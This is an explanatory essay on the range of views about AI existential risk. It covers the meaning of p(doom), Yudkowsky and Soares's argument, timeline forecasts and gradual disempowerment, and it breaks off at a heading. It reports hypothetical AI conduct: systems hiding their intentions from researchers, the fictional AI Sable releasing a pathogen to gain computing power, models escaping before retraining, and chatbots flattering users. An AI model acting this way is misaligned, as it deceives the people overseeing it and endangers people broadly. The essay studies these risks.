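# People Worried About AI Who Expect a Good Future but Take Catastrophe Seriously

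## The range of views among people worried about AI, and the terms for comparing them

Artificial intelligence (AI) worries people for many reasons, including jobs, surveillance and false information. Some researchers, company heads, forecasters and writers have the larger worry that future AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. They disagree about how likely this is. Hundreds of them signed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, which puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signers include people who expect humanity to avoid such a catastrophe and people who do not. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at around 20%, while Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put it above 80%. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe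 Scenarios*, a page of quotations that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

People at the pessimistic end hold the near-certain-doom view. They think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, will almost certainly kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like present methods. The best known of them is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. People with this view generally expect the catastrophe to be sudden.

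People who hold the long-horizon view think catastrophe is a real danger, but expect it to be decades away or to build up gradually. They may think that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will never reach human-level ability, and that whatever eventually does will be hard to control. A reader of Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) suggested that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus may reason this way.

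People who hold the good-median view think things will more likely than not turn out well, but that catastrophe is still a serious risk. They put that risk anywhere from a few percent to nearly 50%. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, puts it at 20% in *My AI Opinions* (2026).

The views can overlap because the near-certain-doom and good-median views differ on the probability of catastrophe, whereas the long-horizon view is mainly about the timing and speed of AI development. A person who expects human-level AI in 2070 and gives a 15% chance of catastrophe could hold both the good-median and long-horizon views.

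### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most human work or, on narrower definitions, most knowledge work. Definitions differ enough to move a forecast by years. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, even if no employer uses it yet. He has two thresholds for superintelligence. The lower is AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and the higher is AI that could produce a century's worth of new technology in a year if it had laboratories and factories. A person's timeline is a probability distribution over when AGI or superintelligence arrives, so a single date usually gives only its middle.

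Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. This is difficult partly because developers train these systems rather than writing the aims into the program line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a large mathematical network until its outputs score well. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the system's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This works to the extent that the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When they cannot, a system that has learned to be honest may score the same as one that has learned to please its raters. Yudkowsky and Soares's page of quotations includes a 2023 warning from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He expected that humans would be unable to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and that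 existing alignment methods would therefore not scale to superintelligence.

An AI takeover happens when AI systems that do not share human aims come to govern the world, whether or not people die. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. It could follow a takeover or happen gradually as people hand more and more decisions to machines. The widest term is existential catastrophe, which covers human extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the discussion of King's essay, one reader traced this wording to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A dictatorship that used perfectly obedient AI to rule forever would be an existential catastrophe but not an AI takeover.

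Three more terms concern the chance to prevent all this. The point of no return is the moment after which humans could no longer stop AI systems from removing them. Alexander notes that it might pass while people still appeared to be in charge, if AI already controlled so much of government and the economy that humans could not coordinate a change of course. A warning shot is an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens the public and governments before that point. Alexander's standard is the level of fear people had of terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, or of COVID in March 2020. A pause is an agreed halt or slowdown in training more capable AI systems.

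### p(doom) and its ambiguities

People in these debates often summarize their view as one number, p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk. It remained shorthand among LessWrong readers and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in the field, began to warn the public.

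The number reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios observed that people inside an AI lab may use such a figure to express enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Most other people compare it with the risk they would accept from a plane or a drug.

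Two people who give the same p(doom) may mean different things, most often because they count different outcomes as doom. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI who joined its board in 2026, published separate estimates for several outcomes in 2023, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks down. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Of that 20%, 11 points came from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within the same ten years, which combines the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for deaths without takeover, and 15 for everything else. Any of these three estimates, 20%, 22% or 46%, could accurately be called his p(doom). Christiano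 warned against reading much into the exact numbers, since he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another.

People can mean very different things by "doom." If it means only human extinction, an AI that killed 99.999% of people and kept the rest alive for study would not have caused it. A contributor to the discussion of *Taboo P(doom)* imagined two people who give the same probability of doom, one thinking of humans being taken apart for their atoms and the other of a slow disempowerment in which nobody dies and everyone may live very well. Preventing these two outcomes would probably require different measures.

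Estimates also cover different periods. Hubinger's figure covers ten years. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated a chance of about 20% that AI would kill her before 2100. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any point in the future. The period matters most for the long-horizon view, since people who hold it can, without contradiction, give a high probability of doom before 2100 and a low one before 2030. If nobody states a date, some listeners will take them for pessimists and others for sceptics.

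Numbers also depend on what a speaker takes for granted. King's list of possible meanings includes the chance of death given AGI and the chance given superintelligence, and neither condition is certain to come about. Estimates also depend on how hard people are assumed to try to prevent disaster. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15% overall, but at more like 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it. *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives a p(doom) of around 80%. Most of the other 20% comes from the possibility that the US government stops everyone on the planet from creating superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely, so the overall figure obscures a near-certainty of doom if superintelligence arrives soon. Yudkowsky and Soares object to single figures because people give high numbers for different reasons. Some think the world cannot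 prevent catastrophe, and others think it can but will not. If listeners mistake the second group for the first, the two writers argue, the pessimism could help bring about a preventable disaster.

The remaining ambiguity is whether a speaker's estimate already accounts for other people's opinions. *Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) defines an independent impression as what you would believe if you didn't update on the mere fact that others disagree, though you can still use their reasons if you know them. In an all-things-considered estimate, you do update on that disagreement, for example by partly deferring to colleagues or to superforecasters (forecasters selected for their accuracy on short-range questions). The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the distinction to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who regretted that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they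 factored in everyone else's.

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work behind modern AI, has given both his own estimate of the risk and one that accounts for other people's views. In a question-and-answer session that year, he said he thought the risk was more than 50%. He said he didn't usually give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower, and that a plausible figure taking account of everybody he knew was "sort of 10 to 20%". Axios quotes only the lower figure, and Yudkowsky and Soares's page quotes only the higher one. Both quote him accurately, but the lower figure implies that he expects to avoid catastrophe and the higher one that he expects it.

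Hinton's 10 to 20% is the better guide to what he would bet on, but his higher figure is more suitable for averaging expert opinions, because the lower one already takes the other experts' opinions into account. If three people have independent impressions of 60%, 10% and 10%, the average is about 27%. If the first person then defers to the other two and reports 20%, the average drops to about 13%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

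Some people would like to stop using p(doom). King calls it a shibboleth. He says some people hold a high p(doom) partly to signal that they belong to the group that worries about AI, a reason unrelated to evidence, and that outsiders find the term easy to mock. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) figures like baseball cards and seem to forget that even 5% would be an emergency. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* records that he dislikes the term and would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

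The case for keeping p(doom) is that the alternatives are vaguer. Almost everyone in this debate would call the risk "serious", including people at 3% and people at 95%. *In partial defence of p(doom)* presents the number as a way to start a conversation. If someone answers below 1%, the next question is whether there is a danger at all, and if they answer 80%, it is what to do. The post on Yudkowsky's objection also favours a range over a word like "probably", which people use in different senses. It recommends giving two figures, one for superintelligence built soon with present techniques and one for everything considered.

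That seems about right for large differences. Different definitions alone usually can't explain a gap as wide as 2% to 80%, but they may fully explain one between 20% and 35%. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* also sorts people by their reasons, chiefly whether they think outside controls on AI can be sufficient, and cautions against comparing the figures directly.

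### What a good median means

A person's median outcome is the middle one when the futures they consider possible are ranked from worst to best and weighted by probability.

| Outcome, from worst to best | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 20% |
| Mediocre | 20% | 40% |
| Good | 60% | 100% |

The running total passes 50% in the bottom row, so this person's median outcome is good. Catastrophe, at 20%, is a tail risk, meaning that it is far worse than the median outcome and less likely than not, but too likely to ignore.

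The median outcome in the table is also the most likely one, but the two can differ. Someone else might give 40% to catastrophe, 5% to a mediocre future, 30% to a good one and 25% to an excellent one. Catastrophe is then the most likely outcome, but the median is still a good future, because catastrophe and a mediocre future add up to only 45%, and adding a good future brings the total to 75%.

Expected value is the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so it depends on how bad the worst one is. If the person in the table values a good future at 100 points, a mediocre one at 0 and catastrophe at −100, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, or +40. If they value catastrophe at −1,000 instead, it is 60 − 200, or −140. The expected value is negative whenever catastrophe is more than three times as bad as the good future is good, but the median stays the same. Someone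 can therefore expect a good future, in the sense of thinking it more likely than not, and also think that building advanced AI is a terrible gamble.

A person's median outcome is good if they give all the outcomes worse than good a combined probability below 50%. Someone who puts 45% on catastrophe can meet this condition if they put nearly all the rest on good futures. Someone who puts 30% on catastrophe, 25% on mediocre futures and 45% on good ones does not meet it, because the first two add up to 55%. So a p(doom) below 50% is not enough to show that someone expects things to go well.

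People worried about AI differ on which outcomes lie between doom and a good future. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) worries that humanity may lock in an acceptable future, perhaps even one that would look utopian today, that is far worse than what it could have had. He counts that as "not doom". Before deferring to other forecasters, Robins gives doom a 42% chance and divides the other 58% into about 15% for narrow escapes and 43% for safe passage. These categories describe how close humanity comes to disaster, so they don't show how likely a good future is.

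## Written positions: near-certain catastrophe, and danger that arrives over decades

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone, but they are not gloomy about technology in general. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they say they are much keener than the average person on nuclear power, genetic engineering, biotechnology and nanotechnology. They also worry somewhat less than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They think the future will probably be wonderful if humanity avoids wiping itself out. They treat superintelligence as a special case because other technologies don't think for themselves or plot ways to escape.

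They also don't think alignment is impossible. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, stresses in his review of the book that they believe humanity could solve the problem by trial and error, the way it learned to fly, if it could try again after failing. They are nearly certain of catastrophe if superintelligence is built with something like present methods. Their argument has four steps: training gives AI aims that nobody chose, a superintelligence pursues those aims at humanity's expense, humanity gets no second try, and the catastrophe happens quickly.

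### Training gives AI aims that nobody chose

Elsewhere in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red and list several motives that could lead it to do so. The AI might like moving its arm smoothly, seeing bright colours, or getting approving looks from the owner. Training rewards the painting whatever the motive, so the AI probably ends up with a jumble of such preferences. These preferences make little difference until the AI becomes much smarter or meets conditions unlike those it trained in.

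The same ambiguity affects chatbots, which may learn to please people instead of helping them. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that current systems have mostly learned to seek approval, citing chatbots that kept flattering users who were sliding into psychosis. It compares this to a squirrel's urge to hoard nuts. Squirrels needed to store food long before they could have evolved an understanding of winter, so they evolved an urge to hoard instead.

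Humans are their other example. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting tasty food, friendship and a modest number of children. The writers ran an informal online poll asking whether people would pay $1 to have one of their chromosomes in each of a million children born next year, which is genetically equivalent to having tens of thousands of children. About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents declined. The writers advise against taking the result very seriously, partly because the hypothetical offer came from "a shady superbeing".

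Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thinks they underrate how much control developers have. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he argues that companies shape their models far more closely than parents shape a child over 18 years, and that hundreds of millions of people would not use the products otherwise. He adds that nobody fully understands Microsoft Windows either, which is why people keep finding security holes in it, but its makers can still shape it and people can still use it. The comparison with evolution also understates developers' control, because a developer can test for flattery and train against it, while evolution had no way to detect and correct humans' developing taste for sugar.

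Yudkowsky and Soares accept that companies can make chatbots behave well for most users in most situations. They care about which motives produce the good behaviour, and what those motives would lead to in a superintelligence. They also think retraining hides problems. They write in *Will there be warning shots?* that when an AI misbehaves, the developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it.

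Another objection is that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they should pick up human values along with human concepts. The supplement's reply, on a page about human training data, is that learning how people use the word "kindness" is different from wanting to be kind. That is true, but it does not show that models won't come to want to be kind. Some worried people have become more hopeful on this point. *How hard a problem is alignment?* is by a writer whose estimate of the risk fell over about five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them. The writer still guesses that only 10 to 20% of the work of alignment is done, and does not expect it to be finished in time.

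### A superintelligence pursues those aims

Yudkowsky and Soares summarize the next part of the argument in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page about the fictional AI in their book. As AI systems become more intelligent, they increasingly take the initiative and pursue their own goals. These goals will differ at least slightly from what anyone intended, and the writers think a slight difference is enough to make an AI prefer a world without people. It could prefer this without hating anyone, because humans use land, energy and materials that it could put to other purposes, and they might try to switch it off.

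People often argue that an AI would keep humans for its own reasons, perhaps because it valued art and humans make art. Elon Musk's company xAI planned to build an AI that would find humans worth keeping because it cared about truth and curiosity. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of reasoning a common mistake and consider an AI that values symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical, but an AI that wanted as much symmetry as possible would have better ways of getting it than looking after eight billion people.

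*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that a little concern for humans might not be enough to protect them, even though a superintelligence with the resources of a solar system would give up very little by sparing the Earth. Its reason is that niceness is not a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice, and it won't necessarily leave humanity a proportionate share of the future. Many partly human-like preferences would give people nothing they would want.

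A more far-reaching objection is that an AI does not have to share human values to be safe, because even one with very strange tastes could reliably refuse to seize power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this possibility in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, one of the critiques listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. Developers could then succeed with many more kinds of AI, since teaching an AI not to do certain things may be easier than teaching it everything people care about. Yudkowsky and Soares see a trained refusal as one more product of the process described in the first step, and think it might not survive a large increase in intelligence.

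They also answer readers who hear hopeful and frightening stories and settle on a medium probability. They think a good future with superintelligence is a narrow target, and they compare it to a prediction that in 200 years exactly eight whales will exist, all of them purple. Someone could write hundreds of stories in which that prediction comes true, but it would still be absurd because it is so specific and nobody is trying to bring it about.

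The comparison depends on the first step. Nobody is working to produce eight purple whales, while thousands of people are working to make AI systems safe and helpful. A good outcome would be a fluke if training gives developers very little influence over an AI's aims, but if it gives them a fair amount, the comparison is a poor guide to the odds. The writers add in a footnote that someone who can only say "maybe it's fifty-fifty" has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response.

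### There is no second try

The third step matters most to the argument, because it turns a difficult engineering problem into a nearly hopeless one. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the period when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its aims, and the period after it becomes capable of both. Researchers can safely test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second.

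They compare this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power, but this would not tell you much. The townspeople could still beat him up, whereas a real dictator could order the army to intimidate parliament. Researchers could try to fool an AI into believing it has a chance to take over, but an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that recognizes a real chance. Researchers could also try to read the AI's mind and predict what it would do, but they would then depend on a theory of how minds change as they become superintelligent, which would also be untested.

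Engineers sometimes get things right the first time, as with some space probes. The two writers say this takes a solid understanding of the system, and that AI researchers lack one. They also use Newton's mechanics to show how a mass of good evidence can mislead. It made very accurate predictions in many areas, but an engineer who relied on it to design a spacecraft that travels near the speed of light would fail. The only hints of trouble were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

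Barak rejects the division into two periods. He argues that AI abilities have grown quickly but continuously, and that different skills pass the human level at different times. Bob would in practice be a long series of Bobs, first an intern, then a junior worker, a manager, the real mayor of a town and the governor of a province. For the catastrophe to come as a surprise, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Barak expects AI systems with bad aims to cause a series of increasingly serious accidents that people could learn from.

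Yudkowsky replied that the problem remains even if progress is continuous. At some point developers move from a situation where they can study their failures to one where a failure kills them, and what they learned earlier still has to hold. Another commenter in the discussion accepted that the two situations differ but asked why the difference should matter so much. The commenter argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change in conditions does not by itself show that a method will fail.

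Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described in the same discussion how the difference could matter. If AI systems can reliably hide their intentions at a level of ability far below what a takeover requires, researchers could study only the systems too weak to hide theirs. Their methods would then have to keep working up to the level where a takeover becomes possible, and the weaker systems might be a poor guide to the more capable ones. Greenblatt called this case relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible, and thought researchers would probably be able to learn something about scheming AI in advance.

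Barak conceded more than the original review suggests. He accepted that people might see many failures, explain them away, and end in catastrophe anyway, in which case humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all". A co-author of his research on scheming warned that training against visible misbehaviour could reduce the observed rate to zero without removing the cause, which would look like progress. The lessons Barak is counting on could then disappear just as they became most important.

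Their disagreement also depends on the pace of progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks AI can complete by the time a skilled human would need. Barak relied on these measurements and took the length to be quadrupling every year, which should leave sizeable gaps between one level of danger and the next. By April 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that it was doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. Progress at that rate can still be continuous, but people have less time to learn from each failure.

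Barak's sharpest complaint is that no experiment on current systems seems able to change the two writers' minds, since they can always say it was done before AI became dangerous. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their critique of the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The two writers do accept one kind of evidence, the understanding that lets engineers succeed on a first attempt. When Barak asked what might change their expectations, a reader suggested a full explanation of how GPT-2 Small works. OpenAI released that model in 2019, and it is tiny by current standards.

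### The end is fast

In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals money, sets up biological laboratories and releases a pathogen that gives people many kinds of cancer. According to a reader's summary, only Sable can treat the disease, and only partly, so desperate governments keep giving it more computing power in the hope of a cure. It uses that computing power to build robots that replace human workers, then makes itself more intelligent and consumes the Earth.

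Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity has essentially lost once a hostile superintelligence exists, even if billions of people are still alive and going to work. Some of the catastrophe would take time, but people would suddenly lose any chance to stop it. In their view, an AI able to win would not make a clumsy attempt that let people shut it down at the last moment.

Their opponents usually dispute how quickly such an AI would appear. They argue that years might pass between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, and that people could use strong AI helpers in that time to strengthen their defences. Yudkowsky replies, as reported in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that progress may look smooth afterwards to someone who knows what to plot, but it needn't look that way to people living through it. Scott Alexander adds in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* that continuous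 progress can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model Alexander was describing, expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of the argument by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, estimated that a three-year period of work on nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. This is one person's guess, but if it is right, slower development could move someone from expecting catastrophe to expecting a good future. For example, a person who put the chance of takeover at 60% without those three years would put it at 20% with them.

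### AGI that is decades away

People who say the danger is decades away may mean that AGI is distant, or that humans will lose control gradually even if AGI arrives soon. Neither claim implies the other. AGI might arrive in 2060 and take over within a week, or it might arrive in 2029 and displace people over the following forty years.

Many people worried about AI used to think AGI was distant, and the AI Futures Project has documented how two of them changed their minds. In April 2025, this research group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Its leaders include Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which each of the two had thought AGI was 50% likely. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts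 at virtually all cognitive tasks, but some of the early figures are reconstructed from forecasts about slightly different milestones.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median date | Lifland's median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
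| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In 2021 Lifland suspected that people who work on AI safety lean towards short timelines, and allowed for this by choosing later dates. AI then did much better on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than Lifland had expected, and within about a year Lifland had moved the forecast ten years closer.

After the group lengthened its median forecasts in 2025, several newspapers reported that it had postponed a confident prediction of doom in 2027. The group replied that it had never been confident about 2027. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland told the podcast AXRP in August 2026 that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The newspapers had also compared the year the group once thought most likely with its new medians, which is misleading because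 the most likely year can come well before the median. The forecasts did get longer, by about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland.

Their timelines have since shortened again. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, both authors moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033, after AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. In August, they reported another small shift toward earlier dates in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Their forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates leave out any delay that governments might impose.

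The August update includes a simple calculation of when AI companies will reach what the group calls an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes programmers twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of about twenty times. The calculation assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially, so it has to go from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. Kokotajlo estimates five months per doubling, or 21 months in total, which gives a date of spring 2028. If each doubling took ten months, the date would be early 2030.

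The group's full model is more complicated, with 33 parameters, and can be far more sensitive. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) singles out the parameter that describes whether growth in task length speeds up. In an earlier version of the model, changing this parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The August revision gives less weight to task length, partly for this reason.

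This uncertainty makes even one person's forecast span a wide range of dates. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195. Lifland's equivalent dates were 2028 and 2165. Both are famous for short timelines, but they also take seriously the possibility that present methods will stall and nobody will find a replacement for generations. They differ only in degree from someone who holds the long-horizon view.

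People who think AGI is probably decades away and also treat catastrophe as a real danger have become harder to find. Hardly any of the leading people working on AI risk give a median later than the mid-2040s. Gary Marcus, who is outside that group, may be an example. He doubts that language models lead to AGI, and he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Others have long timelines without much fear of catastrophe. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Lifland with Mechanize, the company founded by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu. It notes that people can expect equally fast progress on benchmarks and still have longer timelines, if they think benchmark results are weaker evidence of how close AI is to doing real work.

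AI is not necessarily safer if superintelligence is far off. Barak argued that if superintelligence needs a completely different approach, people should expect it later and consider present development less dangerous. A reader answered that several approaches might lead to superintelligence at once, and that a breakthrough could come at any time. Safety methods designed for language models might also be useless on whatever replaced them.

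*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that waiting could increase the danger. Today's leading companies may be more cautious than their successors, and training now needs so much computing power that everyone can see who is doing it. If computing power keeps accumulating before anyone works out how to build AGI, the first system could improve very quickly on existing hardware. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. The essay concludes that an extra year during takeoff is worth more than an extra year before it, because researchers would have the dangerous systems in front of them. The essay predates the recent acceleration, and its case for early AGI depends on early AGI leading to a slow takeoff.

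### Losing control gradually

The claim that humans will lose control gradually does not depend on when AGI arrives. Paul Christiano gave an early and influential version in *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes a slow failure in two parts. He thought catastrophe would probably not look like a powerful, hostile AI suddenly seizing the world.

The first part concerns goals that are easy to measure. AI can learn by trial and error to reduce the number of reported crimes, but it is much harder to train it to prevent crime, because nobody has a reliable count of unreported crimes. Companies can train AI to raise profits more easily than to benefit customers, and to persuade people more easily than to help them find the truth. As AI takes over more of the economy and government, measurable goals are pursued at the expense of the others. The numbers still look good, but people gradually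 lose the ability to tell whether their lives are improving, or to do much about it.

The second part of Christiano's account is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Developers search through enormous numbers of possible systems for ones that perform well, and some of these may seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would pass their tests and spread, because behaving well is a good way to gain influence. After this slow buildup, a war, a cyberattack or some other shock could cause many of them to fail or defect at once, when society could no longer function without them.

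In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Christiano explained why people might not undo the change. Once they have handed their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the system is powerful enough to stop them. By then, almost everyone who does anything in the world is an AI that does not want to go back.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could cause a catastrophe without scheming. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture spreads only if humans pass it on. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, these systems will no longer need people and will lose much of the pressure to keep them satisfied. A government that gets nearly all its revenue from taxes on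 AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, as do some governments with large oil revenues.

The losses can reinforce each other. Companies that rely on AI grow richer and lobby for rules that suit them, and AI-written media make the new arrangements seem normal. Citizens who no longer earn much then have little power to object. Kulveit and colleagues think this could become irreversible without any single AI breakthrough or any AI system trying to harm people. They call the result an existential catastrophe because humanity would permanently lose influence over its future.

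An obvious objection is that people would notice, and that AI assistants that really served them could warn them and help them organise. The paper's answer is that competition is the problem. A company that keeps humans in charge for safety's sake loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down may fall behind its rivals. Everyone might have a perfectly loyal assistant and still live in a society that none of them would have chosen. It is less clear why voters would put up with this for decades while they still had the power to change the law.

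*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions an assumption it finds in scenarios of this kind, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while humans steadily lose power. This assumption is easier to defend over two years than over forty, because a slow process gives people many chances to interrupt it. Anyone who predicts a slow catastrophe therefore has to explain why people would fail to use nearly all of those chances.

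### What speed changes

According to an AI safety textbook by the French organisation CeSIA, the main advantage of a slow takeoff is that if a safety method turns out not to work, developers can correct it before AI becomes much more powerful. Barak's hopes rest on the same idea. Correcting mistakes this way works best when people can recognise the failure. A rogue AI that breaks into a bank is plainly a failure, but a ministry that handles cases faster after replacing its staff with AI looks like a success, even if it is one more step towards disempowerment.

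Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect warnings to help much. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so the warnings will probably be ambiguous and come from systems too weak to be the real danger. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. COVID did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although scientists still dispute whether a laboratory leak caused it.

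The two writers also contrast AI companies with NASA, which lost three astronauts in the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes and fix them, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers cannot yet trace a failure this way, so they might learn little even from a clear warning.

*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that useful warnings have become more likely than early writers on AI risk assumed. Developers now replace their models often, so a model with its own aims might expect to lose them in the next round of training and clumsily try to escape while it still could. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rule out a useful warning. They point out that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq took the opportunity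 to do it, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Both sides therefore recommend preparing a response in advance.

Institutions benefit most from extra time because passing a law or negotiating a treaty commonly takes years. The research group Forethought argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that very rapid progress would bring many disorienting developments besides the alignment problem, and that governments should start preparing now. In Alexander's account of the takeoff debate, if takeoff is fast, a single company may control the whole process, so getting the technical details right beforehand matters most. If it is slow, many companies and countries will have powerful AI, so influencing governments matters more.

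### Whether slow danger is likely

People who hold the long-horizon view can disagree about whether the median outcome is good. One who expects AGI in 2060 may think that researchers will have solved alignment by then, put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and so hold the good-median view. Another may expect AGI in the same year but accept all four steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and so expect everyone to die in the 2060s.

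People who expect a gradual loss of control are just as divided. Kulveit and colleagues say that incremental AI development could lead to catastrophe and that preventing this will take international coordination, regulation and new research. They also say that humanity can navigate the risk, and they do not claim that failure is more likely than success. Someone who accepts their whole argument can still expect a good future if they think governments will make that effort. If they think competition will defeat every attempt at reform, they should expect disempowerment, even if AI never harms anyone on purpose.

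Values matter more here than in the debate over sudden extinction, because people disagree about whether comfortable disempowerment counts as doom. If two people both think it the most likely outcome, the one who finds it tolerable may still call their median outcome good, while the one who sees it as the permanent loss of everything humans might have achieved would report a high p(doom).

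## Written positions: a good outcome is likely and catastrophe is a serious risk

People who expect a good future but take catastrophe seriously rarely sound as sure of themselves as Yudkowsky and Soares. Scott Alexander writes in *Book Review* that when he was awarding grants for AI safety, he asked Yudkowsky's institute why he should fund it instead of newer, more prestigious groups, and the answer was "moral clarity". He counts himself among the majority of people in AI safety, who are uncertain and confused.

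He still quantifies his uncertainty. *My AI Opinions* is the fullest statement of the view that the median outcome is good. It estimates when AGI will arrive, what goals the first unstoppable systems will have, and what life will be like in 2100, with arguments on both sides of nearly every estimate.

### Alexander's timeline

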